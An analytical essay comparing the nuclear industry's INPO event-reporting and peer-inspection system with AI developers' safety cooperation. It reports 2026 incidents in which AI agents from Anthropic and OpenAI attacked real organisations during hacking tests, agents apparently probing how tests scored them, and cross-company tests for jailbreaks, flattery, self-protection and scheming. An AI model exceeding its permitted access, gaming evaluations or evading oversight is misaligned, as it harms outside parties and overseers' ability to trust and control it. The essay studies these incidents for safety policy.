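Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, it would use INPO's best practices. Scott Morris, an industry consultant and former NRC official, was blunter. He said these companies are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly help them do so. He added that newcomers have not yet seen INPO make a plant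 more reliable and are more likely to see it as red tape.

Jeff Place, who leads INPO's work on industry strategy, answered with the argument from shared fate, saying there was a risk "to the entire industry" if its members did not come together. But he also argued that working with INPO lowers costs, and noted that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The cost argument would appeal even to a company that cared nothing about accidents at other plants. Place conceded that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, and said it was inviting newcomers onto a committee that could influence how it works with them.

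The one-in-nine figure makes INPO's position look worse than it is. INPO's supplier programme had 11 companies, including several newer ones such as TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale Power. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with another seven and begun talking to five more. Place said these made up most of the leading companies in new nuclear power. He had also told the American Nuclear Society in a January interview that INPO was engaging with newcomers outside the programme.

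None of the start-ups that Camacho quotes denies that an accident at one company would hurt the others. Their objections concern cost, timing and whether INPO's methods suit small reactors. One would expect such objections from companies that can benefit from the industry's good reputation without paying to maintain it. A start-up also has less reason than an established operator to worry about a rare accident, since it may run out of money within a few years, before one happens.

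The delay matters because some of these companies are moving quickly. By July 2026, Antares, Valar and Aalo had each reached criticality (a sustained nuclear chain reaction in a reactor), according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. None of the three had been in INPO's supplier programme in April. At the same time, the NRC was planning to reduce inspections at power plants, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, partly justified this by citing the industry's own safety culture. If a start-up has an accident and the public blames "nuclear power", INPO's members will suffer even though they had no chance to inspect the company.

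### Whether AI developers share a fate

Bhardwaj uses the word "hostages" for two problems. If one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, he writes, others may feel compelled to follow. He also warns that accidents could tarnish the whole industry. Only the damage to the industry's reputation is shared fate in Rees's sense. The pressure to follow is a race, which gives each company a reason to hurry and to keep what it knows from its competitors. AI companies may face both problems at once.

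In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. If one company's accident harms them all, one might expect companies that had no incident to have suffered too. Bhardwaj gives no evidence that they did. He mentions that AI companies have lost control of their models, but he doesn't report any loss of customers or revenue, and he says only that the industry's reputation could suffer if the trend continues. Victor, too, doubts that any incident so far has been frightening enough to spur the companies into action. Both predict that an accident at one company will harm the others, and they may be right, but the summer's incidents have not yet confirmed it.

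A better test than sales figures alone would be to take a developer that had no incident and see whether its new contracts slowed just after a rival disclosed one. If they sped up instead, the developer benefited from the rival's accident. Sales figures alone would not settle the question because several companies had incidents, so a customer who left one of them might have been reacting to that company's own failure. Demand for AI may also grow so quickly that a developer loses many customers it would otherwise have won and still reports higher revenue.

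An accident at one AI developer could harm the others or send them its customers. A bank that stops trusting one developer's agents can buy another's, whereas a household in 1979 could not switch electricity companies. But if the bank concludes that no company can control such agents, it may stop using them. An accident is more likely to harm every developer if it seems to reveal a problem with AI in general than if it looks like one company's carelessness.

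Regulation seems the most likely way for an accident at one developer to hurt the rest. If a disaster led the government to create the kind of agency that Amodei wants, with the power to block releases, careful developers would have to wait for its approval too. If Victor is right about the weakness of the American government, developers have less to fear from the political reaction to a rival's accident, which weakens one of the main reasons for joining his consortium. New rules could even help large developers by keeping smaller competitors out, as Bhardwaj fears.

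Bhardwaj offers one piece of evidence that the companies already feel exposed to one another. He says that when fierce rivals start arguing for mutual scrutiny, the risk has become collective. The rivals' statements suggest that some executives believe this. But a company that is behind might also welcome a review that slows the leader, so support for scrutiny is weak evidence that one company's accident would harm them all.

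The small number of leading developers helps in some ways. Bhardwaj speaks of a "handful of firms", while INPO has more than twenty members. A handful of companies can more easily notice when one of them takes lessons without giving any, and each has a large stake in the industry's reputation. But with so few competitors, each can also expect to win a large share of the customers who desert a rival, which increases the temptation to stay silent.

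A group of leading American developers would not include every developer whose accident could hurt its members. A serious accident involving a Chinese company's model might frighten American customers and legislators, as Fukushima frightened Germans. American developers could reply that they build their models differently, and if people already distrusted Chinese companies, that reply might be more convincing than it was from nuclear operators. It would be less convincing if the models were similar or the American companies had recently had incidents of their own.

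The nuclear industry tried to solve this problem after Chernobyl by creating the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which was meant to be a global INPO. Blandford and May say that it has no real authority and mainly shares information. They add that differences between countries' laws and priorities make it hard to extend INPO's model abroad. Even so, a company needs information to avoid repeating someone else's failure. An American AI consortium could share warnings with Chinese developers even if it couldn't inspect them, provided its members and their government were willing to help companies they regard as rivals.

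Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to include in a consortium. Their developers can join, but they may not know who runs copies of their models, and they cannot recall a copy or force a user to install a correction. If one of those users causes an accident, every developer may suffer from the public reaction. A confidential notice to the consortium's members would not reach those users, so the developers would have to publish the warning.

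## How reports of significant events travel between companies

Even when companies are willing to warn their rivals, someone has to pick out the failures that matter to other companies, work out what caused them, and check that the recipients acted on the warnings. INPO has done this for American nuclear plants since the early 1980s.

Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, another industry body, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, started to design a system for operators to share what they learned from running their plants. INPO joined in early 1980 and took charge the following year. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains how the early system worked.

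### Sorting thousands of events

INPO got most of its information about events with little effort. The NRC already required operators to send it a Licensee Event Report when certain things went wrong, and operators mailed INPO a copy at the same time. They filed about 4,900 of these reports in 1981, compared with 900 in 1973. The number rose because there were more plants and because stricter standard rules had widened what an operator had to report.

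The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982) told operators that screening several thousand reports a year would be expensive for any one of them, and encouraged them to let INPO do it. Each operator still had to work out what a lesson meant for its own plant and act on it.

Some official reports contained too little information to be useful, so each operator also named someone INPO's engineers could telephone with questions. INPO asked operators to post news of important events on a computer network called Nuclear Notepad, partly to stop rumours. If it heard of an event that nobody had posted, it asked the operator to post it. If the operator did not intend to, INPO asked for permission to post a preliminary notice itself. These requests would not have worked on an operator determined to stay silent, but such an operator would usually have had to report the event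 to the NRC anyway.

An INPO engineer then compared each event with a one-page list of criteria. It counted as significant if, among other things:

- two or more failures had a common cause, or hit systems that should have backed each other up;
- three or more failures occurred that tests could easily have missed;
- the event unfolded very differently from what an engineer would have expected;
- it could have been more dangerous if conditions at the plant had been different; or
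- people made mistakes because they fundamentally misunderstood how the plant behaved.

The last two criteria fit the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse, where the reactor happened to be running at low power. A single failure in a system with a working backup normally did not count as significant, nor did an instrument that had drifted slightly out of adjustment. Doubtful cases, such as a fault that had kept a reactor shut down for ten days or more, went to a middle category for further study. INPO was more careful about discarding reports than keeping them, and required a second engineer to agree independently before it set one aside.

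INPO estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of events received a fuller analysis, which on the 1981 figures would be roughly 150 to 200 a year. The operator and INPO shared responsibility for the analysis, and the reactor's manufacturer helped when needed. The operator might write the analysis itself, lend staff to INPO or comment on INPO's draft. After a major event, investigators would spend two to five days at the plant, interviewing staff and collecting logs and instrument records. INPO, the operator and the manufacturer then resolved their comments on the report before anyone else received it.

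Once INPO judged an event significant, it posted a Significant Event Report on Nuclear Notepad, so other operators could learn of the event before the analysis was finished. Anyone who spotted a mistake in the report could point it out. If the analysis later showed that plants needed to change something, INPO issued a Significant Operating Experience Report, which described the event, explained why it mattered and made recommendations. INPO colour-coded these reports by how soon operators should review them: red for immediately, yellow for promptly and green for in the normal turn.

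The numbers on old Significant Event Reports suggest roughly how many INPO issued. *FOIA Request* (2019), a blog post, lists report 92 of 1984 and report 31 of 1988. If INPO numbered them consecutively, it issued at least that many in those years. By 14 August 1981 it had reached number 64, "Reactor Coolant Leak Due To Technician's Error". An operator would therefore have received perhaps one or two of these reports a week instead of nearly a hundred raw ones.

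### Levels, deadlines and checks today

INPO now sorts its event reports into four numbered levels, which it describes in its chapter of the NRC's national report.

| Level | What prompts the report | What it contains | What a plant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or more significant events, a critically important issue or an adverse trend | Recommendations | Carry them out |
| 2 | An area of concern that applies widely and affects safety or reliability, even if no single event was significant | Recommendations | Carry them out |
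| 3 | Important events | Lessons, but no recommendations | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Notable trends in equipment failures, human performance or other industry-wide problems | Analysis, but no recommendations | Review it and act where appropriate |

Operators have three deadlines for reporting an event, depending on its priority. For the most urgent events, an operator must send INPO a tentative record within six business days of discovery. For the middle category, the operator has 30 days, or until ten days after the end of the month of discovery. For the rest, the operator has 90 days but must supply a complete and final record. Other members can read these records in INPO's database without waiting for INPO to write its own report. INPO does not mention a matching deadline for its own analysis.

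The most serious reports often concern how people work. In 2014 INPO noticed that significant events involving engineering were becoming more common, and issued a Level 1 report called "Integrated Risk—Healthy Technical Conscience". After a similar trend among the people who operate reactors, it issued another, called "Line of Sight to the Reactor Core". INPO says that both trends improved afterwards, but one cannot tell how much of this was due to the reports. An unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whatever anyone does, and INPO also sent teams to more than 20 sites in 2017 and 2018 to work on the operators' problem.

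Inspectors check whether plants have carried out the recommendations in Level 1 and 2 reports. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) works similarly but still uses the older names. According to its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, WANO expects members to carry out the recommendations in these reports, and its inspection teams judge how well they have done so. Its Significant Event Reports are advisory. WANO also prepares training presentations so that the lessons reach plant workers.

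Operators take these checks seriously enough to rehearse for them. USA, a group of nuclear stations that help one another, organised visits to check whether its members had fully carried out the recommendations in "Line of Sight to the Reactor Core". A manager from the South Texas Project led each visit, with colleagues from other stations, and gave the plant a written list of what still needed attention. The visits were meant to ensure that INPO and WANO would not grade the plant's response to any recommendation as unsatisfactory. A plant could prepare for this grading without changing much, but it would at least have to know what the report recommended.

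Even so, plants repeat each other's mistakes. In a British guide to learning from operating experience, the National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015) wrote that many investigations, "if not all", find that the lesson could have been learned from an earlier event elsewhere. Some of this is hindsight, because investigators who know what went wrong can search thousands of old reports for the one that would have helped, while the plant had to pick it out beforehand. But the finding suggests that sending reports is easier than learning from them.

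### A power failure at Brunswick

A 1989 event at the Brunswick nuclear plant in North Carolina shows how a report passed through the system. That June, water from poor drainage caused an electrical fault between a transformer and the turbine building. Maintenance workers trying to find and clear the fault put a cable in the wrong place, and the plant lost two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The operator shut the reactor down, as NRC rules required, because it might have become unstable.

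Under INPO's 1982 criteria this would probably have counted as significant, since one mistake had stopped two pumps. On 27 September, three to four months after the event, INPO sent out a Significant Event Report titled "Loss-of-Offsite Power and Major Plant Transient Due to Lack of Preventive Maintenance". An engineer at another plant could learn from the title alone that maintenance had been the problem. Readers could not learn what had gone wrong at Davis-Besse from the NRC's listing of that event under "valve malfunction".

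The NRC was slower. Its staff did not see a need to warn the industry about Brunswick until December, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The staff dropped their notice after finding, while drafting it, that INPO had already covered the event and was planning a second report, on three plants that had lost power because of insufficient maintenance. The second report would extend INPO's warning from one plant's drains to a problem that any plant might have.

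INPO does not always report an event before the NRC does. The auditors looked specifically for cases in which the NRC had not issued a notice because INPO had already reported the event, and they found about 12 in two years. The NRC issued about 90 notices in each of those years. The auditors also did not track what other plants did with the Brunswick report, so we do not know whether it prevented a similar failure.

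### Why the lessons were useful elsewhere

Nuclear plants have many parts in common. In February 1990 INPO warned operators about a type of low-pressure relief valve after several had leaked or discharged too much water. NRC staff had meanwhile found incorrect nozzle settings on these valves at three plants. An engineer elsewhere could find out in an afternoon whether his plant had such a valve and how its nozzle was set, without knowing much about the plants where the valves had failed.

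Operators also described their equipment in similar terms. They reported failures to a shared database, the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, which INPO was managing by January 1982. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, analysts used it to compare how often parts from different manufacturers failed, in different conditions and at plants of different sizes. If each operator had used its own names for pumps and valves, analysts would have had to translate them all before making these comparisons.

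NRC rules also specified which events an operator had to report, whether or not the operator thought they were interesting. But the NRC did not publish its final rule revising and codifying these requirements until July 1983, more than a year after INPO had described its screening system in print. Participation in the equipment database was voluntary. INPO began with imperfect definitions and improved the system over time.

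INPO reminded operators that it could not write a separate report for each plant, so their own engineers had to look for less obvious ways a lesson might apply. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required operators to have procedures for passing such lessons to their staff. The procedures had to keep staff from routinely receiving so much unimportant information that they missed what mattered.

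### What AI developers share

AI developers already have their own confidential arrangement for sharing some kinds of safety information, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to in March 2025. By May 2026 six companies had taken part (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but xAI had not.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three things the agreement covers. The first is weaknesses in AI models, such as a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate models. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology, hacking or acting without human control.

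The list does not include the causes of a company's own failures. Suppose a developer accidentally connects a test to the open internet and its AI agent attacks a stranger's computer. The developer could report the agent's skill at hacking as a dangerous capability. But other developers would most need to know how it set up the test badly and why nobody noticed. The developer might stretch "weaknesses" to include this information, but the list does not clearly cover it.

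The Frontier Model Forum deliberately chose a narrow agreement. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that companies will keep taking part only if what they receive is relevant enough to act on. INPO had a similar worry about overwhelming operators with paper, but it collected widely and discarded most of what it received, whereas the Forum mostly limits what comes in.

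The agreement also lets members use the information only for safety and security, such as to test models, improve monitoring or plan for incidents. INPO likewise expects its members not to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. Such a rule makes it less risky for a company to share a warning, provided it believes its rivals will obey. This is harder to believe of AI developers, because an engineer who learns how a rival trains its agents cannot easily forget it when working on his own company's agents.

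The Forum says in the brief that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples. It also says that near misses are often better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports to a government, which is close to INPO's view. But the brief describes no deadline for warning other members and no check on whether they act on a warning. In INPO's terms, the Forum has something like Level 3 reports for certain subjects, without the recommendations and inspections that go with Levels 1 and 2.

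A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would go further into the causes of incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for it on 4 August 2026. Companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence and analyse them together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, and the people who ran it, which is much closer to what INPO does after a major event.

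SAFE was still a draft when the alliance announced it, and its backers invited others to help write the rules. The draft principles call for "timely notification" of affected organisations, a phrase that sets no deadline. They also call for guidance that organisations can "implement and verify", so companies would apparently check themselves. Nuclear operators also check themselves, but INPO then sends its own inspectors.

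An exchange's size could also be a difficulty. One with more than a hundred members could reach the many companies that use AI agents without developing them, some of which will see failures that developers never do. But a company will hesitate to describe an embarrassing mistake to so many others, including customers and competitors. SAFE might need to share the full account with a small group and only the lesson with a larger one. INPO similarly sends lessons to everyone but keeps the details of a plant's inspection private.

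Sharing with foreign developers may be harder still. INPO normally passes its event reports to WANO, but says that increasingly complicated American export rules have reduced what it can share. If export rules restrict even advice about running power stations, AI developers should expect at least as much trouble sending technical warnings to Chinese companies.

### Could a warning have helped in 2026?

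In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their AI models had attacked real organisations while being tested for hacking ability. The Anthropic dates below come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
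|---|---|
| April onwards | Anthropic ran misconfigured tests, during which its models breached three outside organisations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the three breaches |

Anthropic's tests began going wrong before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so in principle Anthropic could have warned OpenAI, but only after noticing the problem itself. INPO's shortest deadline runs from the day an operator discovers an event. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to discover a breach by about 1 July for a warning to be sure of reaching OpenAI before 11 July. If it found out later, a warning would probably have come too late even if the system for sharing reports had worked perfectly.

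AI developers can be slow to discover that their own systems caused an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A nuclear operator can misunderstand an accident, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, but it rarely has to learn from an outsider that its reactor was involved. AI developers would therefore need a way for victims to ask all of them at once whether their systems might be responsible for an attack, which INPO never had to provide.

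If Anthropic had known in time, its warning might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, depending on what it said. A notice that described one wrong setting in Anthropic's tests might have been useless to OpenAI, whose tests could have gone wrong for another reason. A broader notice would have had a better chance if it had told developers that a supposedly contained hacking test had reached real organisations, and asked them to confirm that their own tests could not do so and to watch the traffic leaving them. OpenAI could have acted on this without knowing anything about Anthropic's models.

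A warning still might not have worked, because OpenAI's staff could have checked, found nothing wrong and carried on. But pausing a test for a day to check its connections does far less harm than attacking another company, so a warning would have been worth sending even with only a modest chance of success. For the same reason, OpenAI's discovery on 20 July was worth reporting immediately to every other developer. Even if the report came too late to prevent one incident, developers could have used it to search the records of their own past tests for others.

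Some evidence also suggests that the problem was not limited to one company. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute said models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations. This similarity is stronger evidence than a single company's incident for the second premise of the argument for copying INPO, that developers can learn from each other's failures, though it does not prove a common cause. It also shows the advantage of an outsider who can compare several companies' models.

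By July, the Forum's agreement was more than a year old, and its members had a secure way to warn each other about dangerous capabilities. But they needed to recognise sooner that something had happened, and they lacked a prior agreement to report this kind of event.

### What should count as an event

AI developers have no equivalent of the rules that define what a nuclear operator has to report. The Forum warns that a vague definition of a reportable event leads companies to report different things, while a very broad one produces so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. The warning concerns reports to governments, but it could also apply to a private exchange between companies.

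INPO's experience suggests that collecting a wide range of event reports is manageable if someone competent sorts them. Only a few per cent of the roughly 4,900 events it received in 1981 needed a full analysis. But AI agents may produce far more incidents a year, since one company can run thousands of agents at once. Most of their mistakes will be trivial, so an AI institute would need a higher reporting threshold than the NRC's or would have to let developers do the first round of sorting.

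INPO's own criteria could provide that threshold, because few of them depend on reactors. A developer could report any case in which:

- an agent acted on a system that it had no permission to use;
- two safeguards failed for the same reason;
- staff had misunderstood what an agent was able to reach; or
- a harmless failure in a test would have been serious in a product already on sale.

People would argue about borderline cases. INPO's engineers presumably did too, which is why they had a category for events that might be significant and required two people to agree before discarding one.

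The criteria would cover near misses, which may be the most valuable reports. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that successful attacks make headlines, but nobody publishes it when an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. Other companies running similar agents would want to know about such attempts before one succeeds.

### When nobody knows the cause

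Krell also describes a harder problem. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, its maker can usually issue a fix, but an AI agent may misbehave only some of the time, and there may be no faulty line of code to change. A developer that cannot explain why its agent did something seems to have no lesson to share.

INPO's system does not require an explanation at the start. Only a tentative record is due by the most urgent deadline, and a Level 3 report can describe an event without recommending anything. The Forum is right that investigators need time to find root causes, but a developer can promptly report what happened and explain it later.

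Explaining an event may not take long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That is less than the 90 days INPO gives an operator to complete its record of an ordinary event. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. This suggests that developers could look for the same behaviour in tests where agents have a reason to investigate the scoring, though it does not show how to train an agent that would behave better.

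A remedy can also work without a full explanation of the problem, as Bert Dunn's rule for the emergency pumps would have. A developer can block an agent's access to outside computers without knowing why it tries to reach them. Blocking access is less safe than having an agent that does not try, and a sufficiently capable agent might find another way out. But developers can share this partial remedy before they know how to stop agents from trying.

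### When the model has changed before the report arrives

A reactor runs for decades, so a report that takes three months to write will still describe equipment that other plants use. AI developers may replace a model within three months, so a notice about one model's odd response to a particular instruction could be out of date before anyone reads it.

How quickly a lesson goes out of date depends on what it is about. INPO says that the recommendations in its Level 1 reports from the past decade still apply, and those reports were about how engineers make decisions and how operators pay attention to the reactor. The corresponding lessons for AI would concern how developers set up tests, which passwords they give to agents and who watches what the agents do. These habits, and any mistakes in them, can persist through several generations of models, which is a reason to share the lessons even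 after the model involved is no longer in use.

For failures that do depend on the model, SAFE's backers suggest that the exchange could publish reusable tests and rules for detecting bad behaviour, as well as written advice. This is promising because a developer could then run the tests on each new model to see whether an old failure had returned. An AI developer that fixes a fault in one model has to check for it again in the next, whereas Brunswick's operator could expect its improved drains to stay improved.

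## Inspection by peers from rival companies

An event report can describe only a failure that somebody has noticed. INPO also sends teams into plants to look for bad habits before they cause a failure, and those teams include people who do the same work at other plants. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Several AI developers have recently let outsiders test their models or work in their offices, but nobody has yet inspected an AI company the way INPO inspects a plant.

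### One evaluation from start to finish

According to INPO's account in the NRC's national report, each plant still receives a visit about every two years, but since 2021 the visits have alternated between two kinds. A full peer review follows WANO's rules and has traditionally brought 18 to 25 experienced people to the plant. The visit in between, which INPO calls a continuum site visit, has a basic team of four: the INPO employee who monitors that plant, a specialist in how organisations work, a representative who handles the closing meeting, and one person from another operator. INPO enlarges the team if the plant's record warrants it. A plant that runs well therefore receives a large team only about once every four years.

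Since 2014 INPO has followed every plant's operating data continuously, with each monitoring leader watching about six plants. Before a visit, the team studies these data and sends people to observe the plant at a busy time, such as an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling and repairs. Problems are easier to see then than on a quiet day, because people are more likely to take shortcuts when hundreds of jobs have to be finished before the reactor restarts.

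On site, the team compares what it sees with written performance objectives and criteria covering 15 areas. Some areas, such as maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, match departments. Others, such as how the plant plans its work and whether it learns from events elsewhere, involve several departments. The inspectors watch people work and, when the timing allows, observe start-ups, shutdowns and emergency drills.

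The inspectors also watch control-room crews deal with emergencies in a simulator. This part of the evaluation is the most relevant to Three Mile Island. The crew's certificates were in order in early 1979, but an inspector who simulated a stuck valve and a rising water gauge could have seen them turn off the emergency pumps.

INPO also inspects head offices every six years, with a follow-up about halfway between inspections. A plant manager may be unable to fix a shortage of spare parts or engineers if the cause is a decision at headquarters.

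The visit ends with a meeting at which INPO tells the operator's chief executive what the team found. Some findings are firm, such as a list of areas that need work. But the team may also pass on comments that INPO describes as subjective and often intuitive, about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. INPO's department managers add a forecast of how each area will develop over the next six months. A chief executive can act on a hunch immediately, but a government inspector could do little with one, because an agency that penalises a company has to show which rule the company broke.

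The operator then has to deal with the weaknesses, and INPO checks that it has. The monitoring leader keeps watching the data and talking to the plant's managers until the next visit.

Each plant also receives an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, and a poor grade can raise its insurance premium. Some accounts of INPO list four grades instead. The current scale has five, according to INPO's own account from January 2025. That account doesn't mention an earlier scale, but some older evaluations may have used four grades.

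### What a peer notices

Suppose technicians at a plant must sign a form after each step of a pump repair. An auditor who reads the forms will find every signature in place. A maintenance supervisor from another plant who watches the repair might see the technicians do six steps and then sign for all six, because the form is in an office two floors away. The supervisor would know why they do it, and might also know how to stop it if his own plant has moved the forms to the work site.

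Inspectors like him also learn from the plants they visit, so even a visit that finds no fault could improve the inspector's own plant. Staff on loan and in similar liaison posts make up about a third of INPO's technical workforce, and someone who spends 18 months there will see the same job done at many plants. Short assignments spread methods more widely. INPO expected roughly 650 short-term peers in 2025. If all of them came from its 22 members, the average member would have sent about 30 people to look at other companies' plants that year.

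Peers also share their industry's mistakes. A visiting operator with the same training as the crew at Three Mile Island would probably have approved if he had watched them respond the same way in a simulator. A visitor from Davis-Besse might have recognized the mistake, because his own plant had been through a similar event. Peer inspection therefore works better when the visitors' experience differs from their hosts' and when they have learned from event reports what to look for.

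### Whether peers go easy on one another

An inspector from another operator has several reasons to be lenient. His hosts may inspect his plant next year, he may want to work for them one day, and everyone in the industry would rather hear that its plants are well run.

INPO has some protection against lenient inspections by peers. The inspection criteria are in writing, so a lenient inspector has to explain why a weakness described in the criteria is not a weakness at this plant. INPO's own staff run the visit, and they have no plant for the hosts to mark down in return. INPO has years of operating data on each plant, so a good grade for one that often breaks down would look odd to anyone who checked the data. The mutual insurer also sees the evaluation reports, and it would pay for some of the damage if a problem they understated caused an accident.

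All the operators still want to see good grades. INPO says the number of plants in its lower categories has fallen substantially, which could mean that plants have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. INPO also says that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, which lenient grading cannot explain. Outsiders cannot compare grades with performance plant by plant, because INPO keeps the grades confidential.

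Among AI developers the opposite danger may be greater, because a company could gain customers if its criticism delayed a rival's product.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

AI developers have come closest to peer inspection in an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's already released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that would normally have blocked the other's tests.

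OpenAI tested whether Claude obeyed its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether tricks could get it to ignore its safeguards, how often it made things up, and whether it would scheme against the people it worked for. The Claude models followed their instructions well but resisted some of the tricks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often. A company that had tested only its own models might not have noticed the tradeoff it was making between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

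Anthropic put the models into invented situations, many of them long conversations, and checked whether they would flatter users, help with crimes or try to protect themselves. It concluded that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree.

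The exercise is good evidence that rivals have the skill to test each other's models and will publish results favorable to a competitor, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. Both companies warned against treating the scores as an exact comparison, since each knew its own models far better than the other's. The tests covered models that customers were already using, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Nobody from either company visited the other to ask how it trained its models, who could stop a release, or what its staff did when a test went wrong.

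### Musk's proposals

Musk wants such tests to happen before release. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and let rivals examine new models for a week or two before the public gets them. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a security problem and nobody was working to fix it. He doubted that officials who don't build these models could judge whether one was safe to release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Nuclear operators make the same argument for inspection by peers.

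It would also be new. The members of the Frontier Model Forum do not show one another their unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

At a conference in Los Angeles in September, Musk proposed more specifically that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let their competitors run a test harness, a program that puts a model through a fixed set of tests, on each new model. He said that this would be better than companies testing only their own models, though not perfect, and that his rivals had not agreed to it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* (2026).

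With only five or six American developers, nearly every reviewer would be a direct competitor whose own model will be up for review within months. Without agreed tests, a reviewer could easily raise a vague alarm that the developer might need weeks to answer. The companies might equally reach an unspoken agreement not to raise alarms, since each will soon need its rivals' approval. A fixed set of tests would partly address these conflicts of interest, because if five companies run the same tests and one reports an alarming score, the others can check it.

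A week or two is enough time to run prepared tests but probably not to investigate a surprising result. Even a perfect test would cover only the model, and part of the trouble in the summer's incidents was how companies had set up their tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) links to a report that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from one outside testing company, Irregular. If that is right, an engineer who had seen the mistake at one developer could have recognised it at the next, but only by looking at how the tests were built, not by running a test harness on the finished model.

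### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, two days before Musk spoke in Los Angeles, Amodei proposed something closer to an inspection. He suggested that developers let outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside their companies and check their safety practices. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

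OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

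The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer was shorter. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days of work, which a full INPO team does in one day. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

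On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which developers accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length, and the table summarises them.

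| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved during training; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; some researchers | Six people for four months |
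| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success) | Saved copies of the model from that run, records of what it did, and records from monitoring | Not stated; a second, broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, including unreleased ones; the tests and their results; documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe; some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
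| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, in order to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI does not define further | Not stated |

Apollo has the most thorough assignment. It will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not provoke them into it, that they have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim concerns what has happened inside the company, which no test of a finished model can settle.

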